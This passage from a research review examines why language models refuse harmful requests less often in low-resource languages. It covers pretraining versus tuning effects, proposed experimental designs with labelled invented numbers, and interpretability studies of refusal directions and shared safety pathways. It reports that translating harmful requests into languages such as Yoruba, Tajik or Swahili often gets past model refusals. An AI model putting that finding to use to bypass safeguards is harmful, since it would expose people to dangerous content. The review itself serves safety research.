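Grouping by pretraining fitted better than grouping by tuning data both times, and was always significantly better than chance. Grouping by tuning data was significantly better than chance only with the scenario scores. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that the biases come mainly from pretraining.

That is a strong conclusion to draw from silhouette scores so close to 0. On average, models with different pretraining were only 12% further apart than models with the same pretraining. Chance also had a large effect. OLMo tuned on Tulu 2 with three different seeds scored −0.03, −0.68 and 0.10 for negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news too much weight. The results suggest that pretraining mattered more than the tuning data, but they are weaker evidence that it determined the biases.

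Grouping also gives a single answer for all 32 biases and can't reveal an interaction. The paper's average scores for individual biases show more variety:

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu 2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu 2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Endowment effect | −0.55 | −0.15 | −0.06 | −0.18 |

The framing effect, in which the wording of a choice changes the decision, depended on the pretrained model and hardly at all on the tuning data. Loss aversion, giving losses more weight than equal gains, depended on the tuning data. For the endowment effect, overvaluing what one owns, tuning on Tulu 2 instead of Flan lowered OLMo's score by 0.40 but raised T5's by 0.12. This apparent interaction may be noise, because the three runs of T5 with Flan ranged from −0.51 to 0.34. Among 32 biases, a few would fit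 any of these patterns by chance. Even so, the table is a reason not to assume that refusals and warmth have the same main cause.

As a check, Itzhak and colleagues tested six models that other developers had tuned from Llama 2 7B or Mistral 7B, using either Tulu 2 or ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. Grouping the models by pretraining again fitted better than grouping them by tuning data, with silhouettes of 0.096 and 0.014. But six models can be split into two groups of three in only 10 ways, so the pretraining split would rank first by chance 10% of the time, and the check could not have reached the usual 5% threshold for significance.

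The study is useful for research on differences between languages mainly because of its method. All the tests were in English, none measured refusals or values such as warmth, and the models had no preference tuning. OLMo and T5 also differ in much more than their pretraining text. T5 is larger, has a different architecture, and learned by filling in missing passages, while OLMo learned by predicting the next token. Any of these differences could explain why models with the same pretraining were alike. Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining one architecture on different text but decided it would cost too much.

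### Two pretraining runs on the same text

Two models with the same architecture and pretraining text can behave differently if they come from separate pretraining runs. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured how much in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They started with 75 1-billion-parameter models that another project had pretrained, three on each of 25 corpora. They gave each model the same safety tuning twice, with different seeds, and tested the resulting 150 models on disguised harmful requests.

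The choice of corpus accounted for 49% of the variation in how often the models failed to refuse, the pretraining run for 32% and the tuning seed for 19%. These shares are uncertain, with a 95% interval of 12% to 70% for the corpus. Which requests a model failed to refuse depended even more on the run. Across requests, failure rates correlated at 0.98 between two models tuned from the same run, 0.81 between models from separate runs on the same corpus, and 0.78 between models from different corpora. The models in Itzhak and colleagues' groups may therefore resemble each other partly because each group came from one run of OLMo or T5, regardless of the text used in that run.

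Ability scores can be much steadier. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average scores between 54.0 and 54.5 for three pretraining runs of a 3-billion-parameter model. It repeated only one configuration because its experiments at this size already used about 1.07 trillion tokens. Stable ability scores do not imply that refusal rates are equally stable.

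### A two-by-two design for languages

Some evidence suggests that the effect of the tuning language depends on the model. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, further tuned six small chat models on 1,000 harmless examples, in English or in one of eight translations. Gemma 3 1B complied with far more harmful requests after tuning in every language except Irish. Qwen3 0.6B complied with fewer after tuning in every language except Chinese, but the drop may have occurred because the tuning damaged such a small model. The models differed in both pretraining and earlier tuning, so the study can't show which was responsible for the different results.

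To find out, researchers can replace Itzhak and colleagues' two unrelated models with two versions of one multilingual base model. They would continue pretraining one version on professional Hindi text, such as manuals and official reports, and the other on conversational Hindi text, matched for length and topic as in the genre experiment proposed earlier. They would then tune one copy of each version on English examples alone and another copy on the same number of examples, half in English and half in Hindi.

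The outcome could be the refusal gap, meaning the percentage of harmful requests that a model refuses in English minus the percentage it refuses in Hindi. The following numbers are invented to show the calculation:

| Hindi pretraining text | Gap after English-only tuning | Gap after balanced tuning | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional | 30 points | 8 points | 22 points |
| Conversational | 26 points | 6 points | 20 points |

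Three numbers summarise the table:

tuning effect = (22 + 20) / 2 = 21

genre effect = [(30 − 26) + (8 − 6)] / 2 = 3

interaction = 22 − 20 = 2

On average, balanced tuning reduces the gap by 21 points, and professional text makes it 3 points larger than conversational text does. The interaction is the difference between how much balanced tuning reduces the gap with professional text and how much it does with conversational text. It is small here, so an experiment on either version alone would give nearly the right tuning effect. If the gap with conversational text had been 12 points without balanced tuning and 6 with it, the interaction would have been 16 points, and a single tuning effect would describe neither version well.

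The interaction also depends on whether the reduction in the gap is measured in points or as a proportion. Balanced tuning removes slightly more points with professional text (22, versus 20 with conversational text), but a slightly larger share of the gap with conversational text (77%, versus 73%). Researchers should choose the scale before they see the results. They should also report the refusal rates themselves, since a gap can shrink because the model refuses less in English.

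### How much of the result could be noise

Suppose the researchers repeat the tuning with n = 3 seeds in each cell, and results within a cell have a standard deviation of s = 2 points. The standard errors are then

tuning effect and genre effect: s / √n ≈ 1.2

interaction: 2s / √n ≈ 2.3.

The interaction has twice the error because it adds up the errors of all four cells without averaging. An interaction of 2 points could easily be chance. The researchers would need 16 seeds in each cell to get a standard error of 1.

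The tuning effect is about 18 times its standard error. The genre effect is about 2.6 times its standard error, which would normally count as significant, but it is not secure because the three seeds change only the tuning and each genre has just one pretraining run. If one run happened to produce a larger gap than another run on the same text would have, the difference would appear as an effect of genre.

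Chang and colleagues' results suggest how serious this could be. In their models, the variance between pretraining runs was 32/19 of the variance between tuning seeds. If the same ratio held here, the variance between runs would be 4 × 32/19, or about 6.7. The genre effect compares one run with another, so its standard error would be

√(6.7 + 6.7 + 1.3) ≈ 3.8,

which is larger than the effect itself. The tuning effect suffers much less, because the researchers apply both tuning datasets to the same two runs. If a run raises the gap equally under both, the increase cancels out.

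Repeating the pretraining is therefore a better use of resources than adding tuning seeds. With three pretraining runs for each genre and one tuning seed, the experiment still produces 12 tuned models, but the standard error of the genre effect falls from 3.8 to 2.4. Reducing it to 1.5, half the size of the effect, would take about eight runs for each genre. These figures may be too high, because Chang and colleagues' models came from separate runs from scratch, and versions that continue from one shared base model probably differ less.

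Lu and colleagues' experiment has this weakness too, because its three seeds varied only the tuning and testing. But they found the same pattern in a second model family, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

Their results also suggest how much text to add. The benefit of safety text was 9.1 points when the added text equalled about 1% of the model's earlier pretraining, 3.0 points at 0.1%, and about 0.5 at 0.01%. A small amount of conversational Hindi might likewise have no visible effect on a model already trained on trillions of tokens. At 1% per run, 16 pretraining runs, eight for each genre, would together take about 16% of the computation needed to train the base model from scratch.

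### Choosing the languages

Languages with a lot of pretraining text usually have a lot of tuning data too, so researchers need some languages with plenty of text but little tuning data, and others with the reverse.

In an experiment, researchers can create these combinations themselves. Neuwinger and colleagues' safety prompts cover 44 languages, so researchers could tune one copy of a model on examples in half of them and another copy on examples in the other half. Each half should include languages with a lot of pretraining text and languages with little. Researchers could then compare the model's behavior in each language with and without safety examples in that language.

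Related languages should stay in the same half of the experiment, tuned or untuned. In Krasnodębska and colleagues' tests, Polish and Czech had similar rates of harmful answers whatever the tuning data, and so did Portuguese and Spanish. If Polish were in the tuned half and Czech in the untuned one, the Polish examples might reduce harmful answers in Czech too, making the effect of tuning look too small. Script matters for a similar reason, since languages that share an alphabet share more tokens. Hawkins and colleagues chose their languages to vary in script and presence on the web.

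Released models include a few useful exceptions to the usual pattern. Meta's multilingual SFT data for Llama 3 covered Thai and Hindi but not Russian or Japanese, which have more text online. If tuning coverage matters most, Llama 3's behavior should be closer to its English behavior in Thai than in Russian. If the amount of pretraining text matters most, its behavior should be closer in Russian. This comparison suits general helpfulness better than refusals, because Meta did not disclose the languages of its safety examples.

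### Adding the amount of text as a third factor

A researcher can also test the pretraining-quantity explanation by training each version on either a small or a large amount of Hindi. With two genres, two amounts and two tuning datasets, the design has eight cells. Every model contributes to the estimate of every effect, so the added models also make the estimate of the tuning effect more precise. In the invented example, eight cells with three seeds each would reduce the standard error of the tuning effect from 1.2 to 0.8, again counting only the noise from tuning.

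Changing the amount of Hindi also changes either the amount of English or the length of training, a choice Mukherjee and colleagues faced with their bilingual models. Repeating a smaller set of Hindi documents until the number of tokens is equal would instead change the variety of the text but not the length of training. Lu and colleagues repeated their safety text 2.3 times and found that a single pass gave most of the benefit.

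The most informative result would be how much the effect of the tuning data depends on the amount of pretraining text. If balanced tuning closed the gap only in the versions pretrained on plenty of Hindi, that would explain why multilingual tuning left most of the gap in Llama 2 but almost none in Apertus.

A cheaper first test could be to tune the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Apertus 8B, once on Shen and colleagues' translated examples and once on Neuwinger and colleagues' data. If the gap stayed large in Llama 2 with either dataset and small in Apertus with either, the difference would lie in the base models. It could still be due to something other than the amount of pretraining text, as with OLMo and T5.

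### Open models with data from both stages

*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), which tests requests that are partly in Spanish or Chinese, suggests uneven language coverage in pretraining or in safety tuning as possible reasons for its results. It notes that testing this requires a breakdown of the training data by language as well as controlled comparisons. Few developers publish enough for that. The main candidates are:

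| Models | Pretraining text | Tuning data | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataDecide, up to 1B | 25 public corpora, with three runs of each at 1B | None, but Chang and colleagues added the public Tülu 3 data | Measuring differences between runs |
| OLMo 7B | Public, mostly English | Tulu 2 | Cross-tuning in English |
| T5 11B | Public, English | Flan | Cross-tuning in English |
| Olmo 3 | Public, mostly English | Public, with some multilingual examples | Adding other languages to a mostly English model |
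| Apertus | Public, many languages | Public SFT data, over half not in English | Experiments in several languages |

Apertus is the best starting point for an experiment with Hindi because its base model was trained on many languages. A researcher using Olmo 3 would probably have to add a lot of Hindi text before either kind of tuning could work.

Newer versions of these models also show why the experiment should measure over-refusal. In Neuwinger and colleagues' tests, Olmo 3.1 32B gave harmful answers to none of the original English requests but to 13.7% of the translated ones. For Apertus v1.5 8B, the figures were 0.0% and 1.9%. But Apertus v1.5 also refused 25.1% of harmless requests, up from 10.2% for the previous 8B version, so part of its smaller gap may come from refusing more in general.

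### What a regression over existing models can replace

A cheaper method than repeated pretraining is to collect results from many existing models and languages and fit a regression, such as

gap = b₀ + b₁ log(pretraining text) + b₂ log(tuning data) + b₃ genre + b₄ genre × log(tuning data),

where genre could be the share of a language's text that is conversational. Each coefficient estimates one factor's contribution with the others held constant, and b₄ measures the interaction.

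Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026), in *ALEE*, made a simpler calculation for a model that converts sentences into numbers so that software can compare their meanings. The model's developers had published the amount of pretraining and fine-tuning data in each language. The model had to pick which of two nearly identical English sentences matched a sentence in another language. On three test sets, accuracy correlated more strongly with the amount of fine-tuning data in a language (0.62 to 0.68) than with the amount of pretraining text (0.34 to 0.55).

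The fine-tuning data therefore seems more important for this task, which has little to do with refusals or values. But Michail and colleagues calculated each correlation separately. Languages with more fine-tuning data also tend to have more pretraining text, so each correlation may include some of the other stage's effect.

A regression that includes both amounts would reduce this problem but not remove it. If the two amounts correlate at r across languages, the standard error of each coefficient is 1/√(1 − r²) times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. At r = 0.9, it is about 2.3 times as large, and a researcher would need roughly five times as many languages to compensate. Related languages and models from the same developer also add less information than the same number of independent ones would.

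Regression can replace an experiment for predicting which languages are likely to have large gaps. It can also show whether an effect from a small experiment appears in full-size models and in dozens of languages. It can't replace an experiment as evidence of cause, because developers don't choose their data at random. A company that collects a lot of conversational Hindi may also hire more Hindi-speaking raters and check its translations more carefully. If the regression leaves out the raters and the checks, their effect will appear to come from the genre of the text.

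## What measurements inside the model add

When a model answers a harmful request in Igbo, the answer alone doesn't show why. The model may have processed the request as an ordinary question, in which case the cause is probably too little Igbo text in pretraining. Or it may have identified the request as harmful and still not refused, which would mean that the refusals it learned in English did not carry over to Igbo. With open-weight models, researchers can look for this difference in the numbers the model computes as it processes the request.

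### Directions and how to compare them

A language model processes text in a series of layers, typically a few dozen. Each layer represents every token as a list of up to several thousand numbers, called activations. These numbers work like coordinates, so each request has a position in a space with that many dimensions.

To find out how a model represents harm, researchers give it harmful and harmless requests, record the activations at one layer and average them for each group. The difference between the averages is a direction:

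r = average(harmful) − average(harmless).

They can calculate r separately for English and Hindi, then compare the two directions by their cosine similarity:

cos(r_E, r_H) = (r_E · r_H) / (|r_E| |r_H|).

The dot product r_E · r_H multiplies the matching coordinates and adds the results, and |r| is the length of r. A cosine of 1 means the directions are the same, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they are opposite. For example, if activations had only two coordinates, with r_E = (4, 0) and r_H = (2, 1), the dot product would be 8 and the cosine 0.89.

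The cosine ignores length, which also matters. Dividing the dot product by the squared length of r_E gives 8/16, so harmful and harmless requests are only half as far apart along the English direction in Hindi as they are in English. If the model refuses only when a request lies far enough along that direction, harmful Hindi requests may fall short even though the two languages' directions are nearly parallel.

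### Neurons that respond to toxic text

The clearest evidence from inside a model concerns toxic text. Li and colleagues made six models less toxic in 17 languages by tuning them on English alone. To find out why this worked, they examined the neurons of the smallest model, mGPT. Neurons are small units that respond to a pattern in the model's activations and then make certain words more likely.

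The researchers trained a classifier to recognise toxic English comments from mGPT's activations. They picked 100 of the model's 196,608 neurons, those whose output best matched what the classifier had learned. Thirty-six of these were active when the model continued English prompts designed to draw out toxic text. Some of the 36 make words on one theme more likely in several languages. One does this for sexual words in English, Spanish, French, Italian and Russian.

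The same 36 neurons responded to toxic prompts in many of the 17 languages, and Li and colleagues found that the neurons' activity fell in all 17 after English tuning. When the researchers turned these neurons down directly, without any tuning, average toxicity fell from 0.175 to 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the neurons help to produce toxic text.

Since mGPT is a base model, the neurons must have started contributing to toxic text in several languages during pretraining, and English tuning only had to reduce their activity. However, Li and colleagues used English text to find these neurons, so they would have missed any that produce toxic text only in Hindi or Korean.

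### Whether refusal has one shared form

Researchers disagree about whether refusals work in a similarly shared way. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, argued that they do. By "safety-aligned", the researchers mean languages in which a model reliably refuses harmful requests. They machine-translated harmful and harmless English requests into 13 languages and calculated a refusal direction for each language in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. The directions were roughly parallel, and those from German, Chinese and Thai influenced refusals in the other languages much as the English one did.

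If the direction is shared, something else has to explain why models refuse less in some languages. Wang and colleagues point to poor separation outside English, where the activations for harmful and harmless requests lie closer together. They measured this with the silhouette score, which is higher for compact, well-separated groups.

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language among the 14 that Wang and colleagues tested. Ivanova therefore repeated the tests on Qwen2.5 14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026). In the table, the Llama figures come from Wang and colleagues and the Qwen figures from Ivanova.

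| Model | Language | Harmful requests answered | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | English | 1.9% | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | German | 3.5% | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Thai | 10.0% | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Chinese | 11.9% | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yoruba | 82.9% | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | English | 4.9% | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.09 |
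| Qwen2.5 14B | Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Tajik | 92.0% | 0.07 |

In Qwen, the languages with poor separation between harmful and harmless requests are the ones in which the model answers most harmful requests. Llama doesn't fit this pattern. Its silhouette score is higher in Yoruba than in German, yet it answered 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and under 4% in German. Wang and colleagues think the Yoruba score is misleadingly high because the harmful requests form a compact group, which raises the score even if the harmless ones are close by. Either the score is a poor measure of separation here, or poor separation is not the main reason for Llama's failures in Yoruba.

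Ivanova found that the direction is shared only to a degree, depending on how well the model refuses in the language the direction comes from. The Belarusian direction influenced refusals in most of the languages tested, almost like the English one. The Bashkir and Tajik directions had no reliable effect in any language, including their own. The method may partly explain this. If a model answers nine out of ten harmful requests in Tajik, the difference between its averages for harmful and harmless requests probably has little to do with refusing.

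Strengthening the English direction also worked unevenly. It reduced the share of harmful requests that Qwen answered from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, but only from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. All three languages use the Cyrillic alphabet, so script can't explain why it worked better in Belarusian. The reason might be that Belarusian is similar to Russian, so a model can apply much of what it learned from Russian text.

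The result also depends on the layer. At layer 30, where Ivanova measured the English direction, its cosine with the Bashkir direction was about −0.01. The similarity was greatest at layers 35 to 40 for Bashkir and 20 to 25 for Tajik. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) likewise found that the layers with the strongest signals for harmful and harmless requests vary by model and language. A cosine near zero at one layer therefore doesn't rule out similarity between two languages' directions at other layers.

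Ivanova tested only one model and checked the machine translations using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Farsi rather than of the three languages themselves. If the Bashkir requests were garbled, the model would separate them poorly and refuse few of them, regardless of what it had learned about refusing.

### A weak link in four African languages

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) used better test material. Native speakers of Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili corrected machine translations of harmful questions and wrote versions adapted to local culture. The researchers then compared each language's direction with the English one in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the cosine similarity between the two directions at layer 16 for the literal translations and, in brackets, the share of the English difference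 that appears in the other language.

| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 0.07 (2.1%) | −0.15 (−7.4%) | −0.04 (−1.2%) |
| Hausa | −0.02 (−0.6%) | −0.03 (−1.6%) | 0.03 (1.0%) |
| Swahili | −0.15 (−7.4%) | 0.46 (27.3%) | −0.02 (−1.1%) |
| Twi | 0.08 (3.7%) | 0.12 (5.8%) | 0.14 (8.6%) |

Eleven of the twelve shares were below 10%. The exception was Swahili in Llama, where the direction was about 59% as long as the English direction and partly aligned with it. In one of the paper's examples, Mistral complied with a harmful Swahili request in coherent, grammatical Swahili, so poor command of the language doesn't explain every failure.

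The adapted questions gave almost the same directions as the literal translations, with cosine similarities of at least 0.95. That may overstate how similarly the models treat the two sets of questions, because both directions are measured from the same average over harmless prompts. Anything that distinguishes those prompts from both sets of questions, such as their topics, makes the two directions more alike.

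Oppong and colleagues call their evidence correlational, because they did not change the activations to see whether refusals changed. They also warn that the models split Amharic words into many small fragments, which may distort the activations for reasons unrelated to safety. English was their only comparison language in which the models refuse reliably, because they knew of no other suitable one for models of this size. Thai might have worked, since Llama 3.1 8B refused about 90% of harmful Thai requests in Wang and colleagues' tests. Without a second such language, we can't tell how low the cosine can be while the models still refuse reliably.

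### Registering harm without refusing

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* is the most direct test of whether models detect harm in languages where they fail to refuse. It tests the same three models as Wang and colleagues, in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages, but only 43.9% in Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba.

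The researchers calculated one direction from the ten high-resource languages and scored every request by how far it lay along that direction. They calculated the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, and would be 0.5 for guessing. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages, including several where the models rarely refused.

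However, harmful requests in low-resource languages had lower scores on average. Suppose a model refuses any request that scores above 6, and harmful requests average 10 in English and 5 in Khmer, while harmless ones average 2 in English and 1 in Khmer. The model separates harmful from harmless requests in both languages but refuses mostly in English. Consistent with this, strengthening the direction restored many refusals, and low-resource languages needed a larger increase.

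These results support the tuning-coverage explanation, because the models seem to have the information they need to refuse. But the results are hard to reconcile with those of Oppong and colleagues. A cosine of −0.15 for Amharic in Llama implies that harmful requests score slightly lower than harmless ones on average, while the 23-language study reports an AUC well above 0.5 in every language. The two studies used different prompts and measured Llama at different layers (16 and 10), and one took its direction from English alone. Any of these differences could contribute to the discrepancy.

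It is also unclear what the direction represents. Wang and colleagues call it a refusal direction and the 23-language study calls it a harmfulness direction, but both calculate it in essentially the same way. In English, the harmful requests are mostly the ones the model refuses, so the average difference could reflect recognising harm, preparing to refuse, or both. It may also reflect vocabulary, because the harmful requests came from lists of dangerous instructions and the harmless ones from a general instruction dataset. A Khmer request that mentions a bomb might therefore score high even if the model misunderstood what the user wanted.

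In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) avoided much of this problem by pairing each of 385 harmful prompts with a harmless one of the same structure and length, and by measuring harm and refusal separately. For each of 18 languages, they trained a classifier to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts using the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B.

In 13 of the languages, including Hindi, Turkish and Swahili, the AUC was at least 0.85 from the early layers on. In Yoruba and Zulu, it fell almost to chance in the late layers. Both kinds of failure therefore seem to occur. In Hindi and Swahili, the models often represented the harm, but the signal was too weak in the direction associated with refusing. In Yoruba and Zulu, the representation of harm itself was poor.

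Ifebi and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each language, so a high AUC shows that the activations contain the information, not that the model can use it. The machine-translated prompts may also partly explain the poor results in Yoruba and Zulu.

### Shared safety pathways

Researchers can also study transfer by identifying the parts of a model that produce refusals in each language and measuring how much they overlap. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) did this with individual neurons. In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to pathways, the connections between such neurons in neighbouring layers. They looked for pairs of neurons that were active together more on harmful requests than on harmless ones, and for pairs in which changing one neuron changed the next.

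The researchers compared English with nine other languages, including Chinese, Bengali, Swahili and Nepali. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B gave harmful answers less often in languages that shared more pathways with English. The more pretraining text a language had, the more the neurons in those shared pathways responded as they did in English. This suggests that pretraining affects how much of the English safety tuning carries over to another language.

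Miao and colleagues then tuned only the weights in the English pathways, less than 1% of each model. They used English safety examples alone in one run and added translations in another. The table gives the rate of harmful answers across languages on two sets of harmful requests.

| Tuning data | Gemma 2 9B, AdvBench-x | Gemma 2 9B, MultiJail | Qwen3 8B, AdvBench-x | Qwen3 8B, MultiJail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
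| English only | 1.2% | 3.9% | 5.9% | 23.4% |
| English and other languages | 0.2% | 2.3% | 1.8% | 8.3% |

In Gemma, English examples accounted for most of the improvement, since the rates before tuning were 3.8% and 12.3%. In Qwen3, they may not have helped on MultiJail. The paper gives the rate before tuning as 15.2% in one table and 28.1% in another that covers two more languages.

Miao and colleagues conclude that English safety training does not transfer reliably without examples in other languages. Those examples don't have to be in the target language, though. When they left one language at a time out of Gemma's safety training, the average rate in the omitted language still fell from 10.1% to 3.9% on MultiJail. The runs with translations probably used more examples in total, which could explain part of their advantage, as it could in the behavioural tests of English-only tuning.

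### Traces of both training stages

Apart from mGPT, the models in these studies had all been through post-training, so their activations reflect both pretraining and post-training. Poor separation of harmful and harmless requests in Yoruba could mean that the model saw too little Yoruba in pretraining, or that safety tuning pushed the two kinds of request apart in English but had little effect in Yoruba. Tuning can rearrange what pretraining produced, as it did with the preferred and rejected answers in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*.

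Researchers could better separate the effects of pretraining and tuning by comparing the activations of a base model and its tuned version. If the base model distinguished harmful from harmless requests equally well in English and Yoruba, and tuning moved only the activations for English requests towards refusal, the likely cause of the difference in behaviour would be incomplete transfer of the safety tuning. The models studied so far have at most 14 billion parameters, and much larger ones may represent harm more uniformly across languages.

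Even a clear gap in the base model would not show whether the Yoruba text was too scarce or of the wrong genre. No published study appears to have measured how genre affects a model's activations in different languages, or compared warmth in this way. A researcher could start by calculating a warmth direction separately for Hindi and Russian, using pairs of warm and blunt answers that give the same advice. If, in both languages, personal blogs lay further along that direction than manuals, the model would at least associate genre with tone. To find out whether that association affects the model's advice, the researcher would still have to change the pretraining text.
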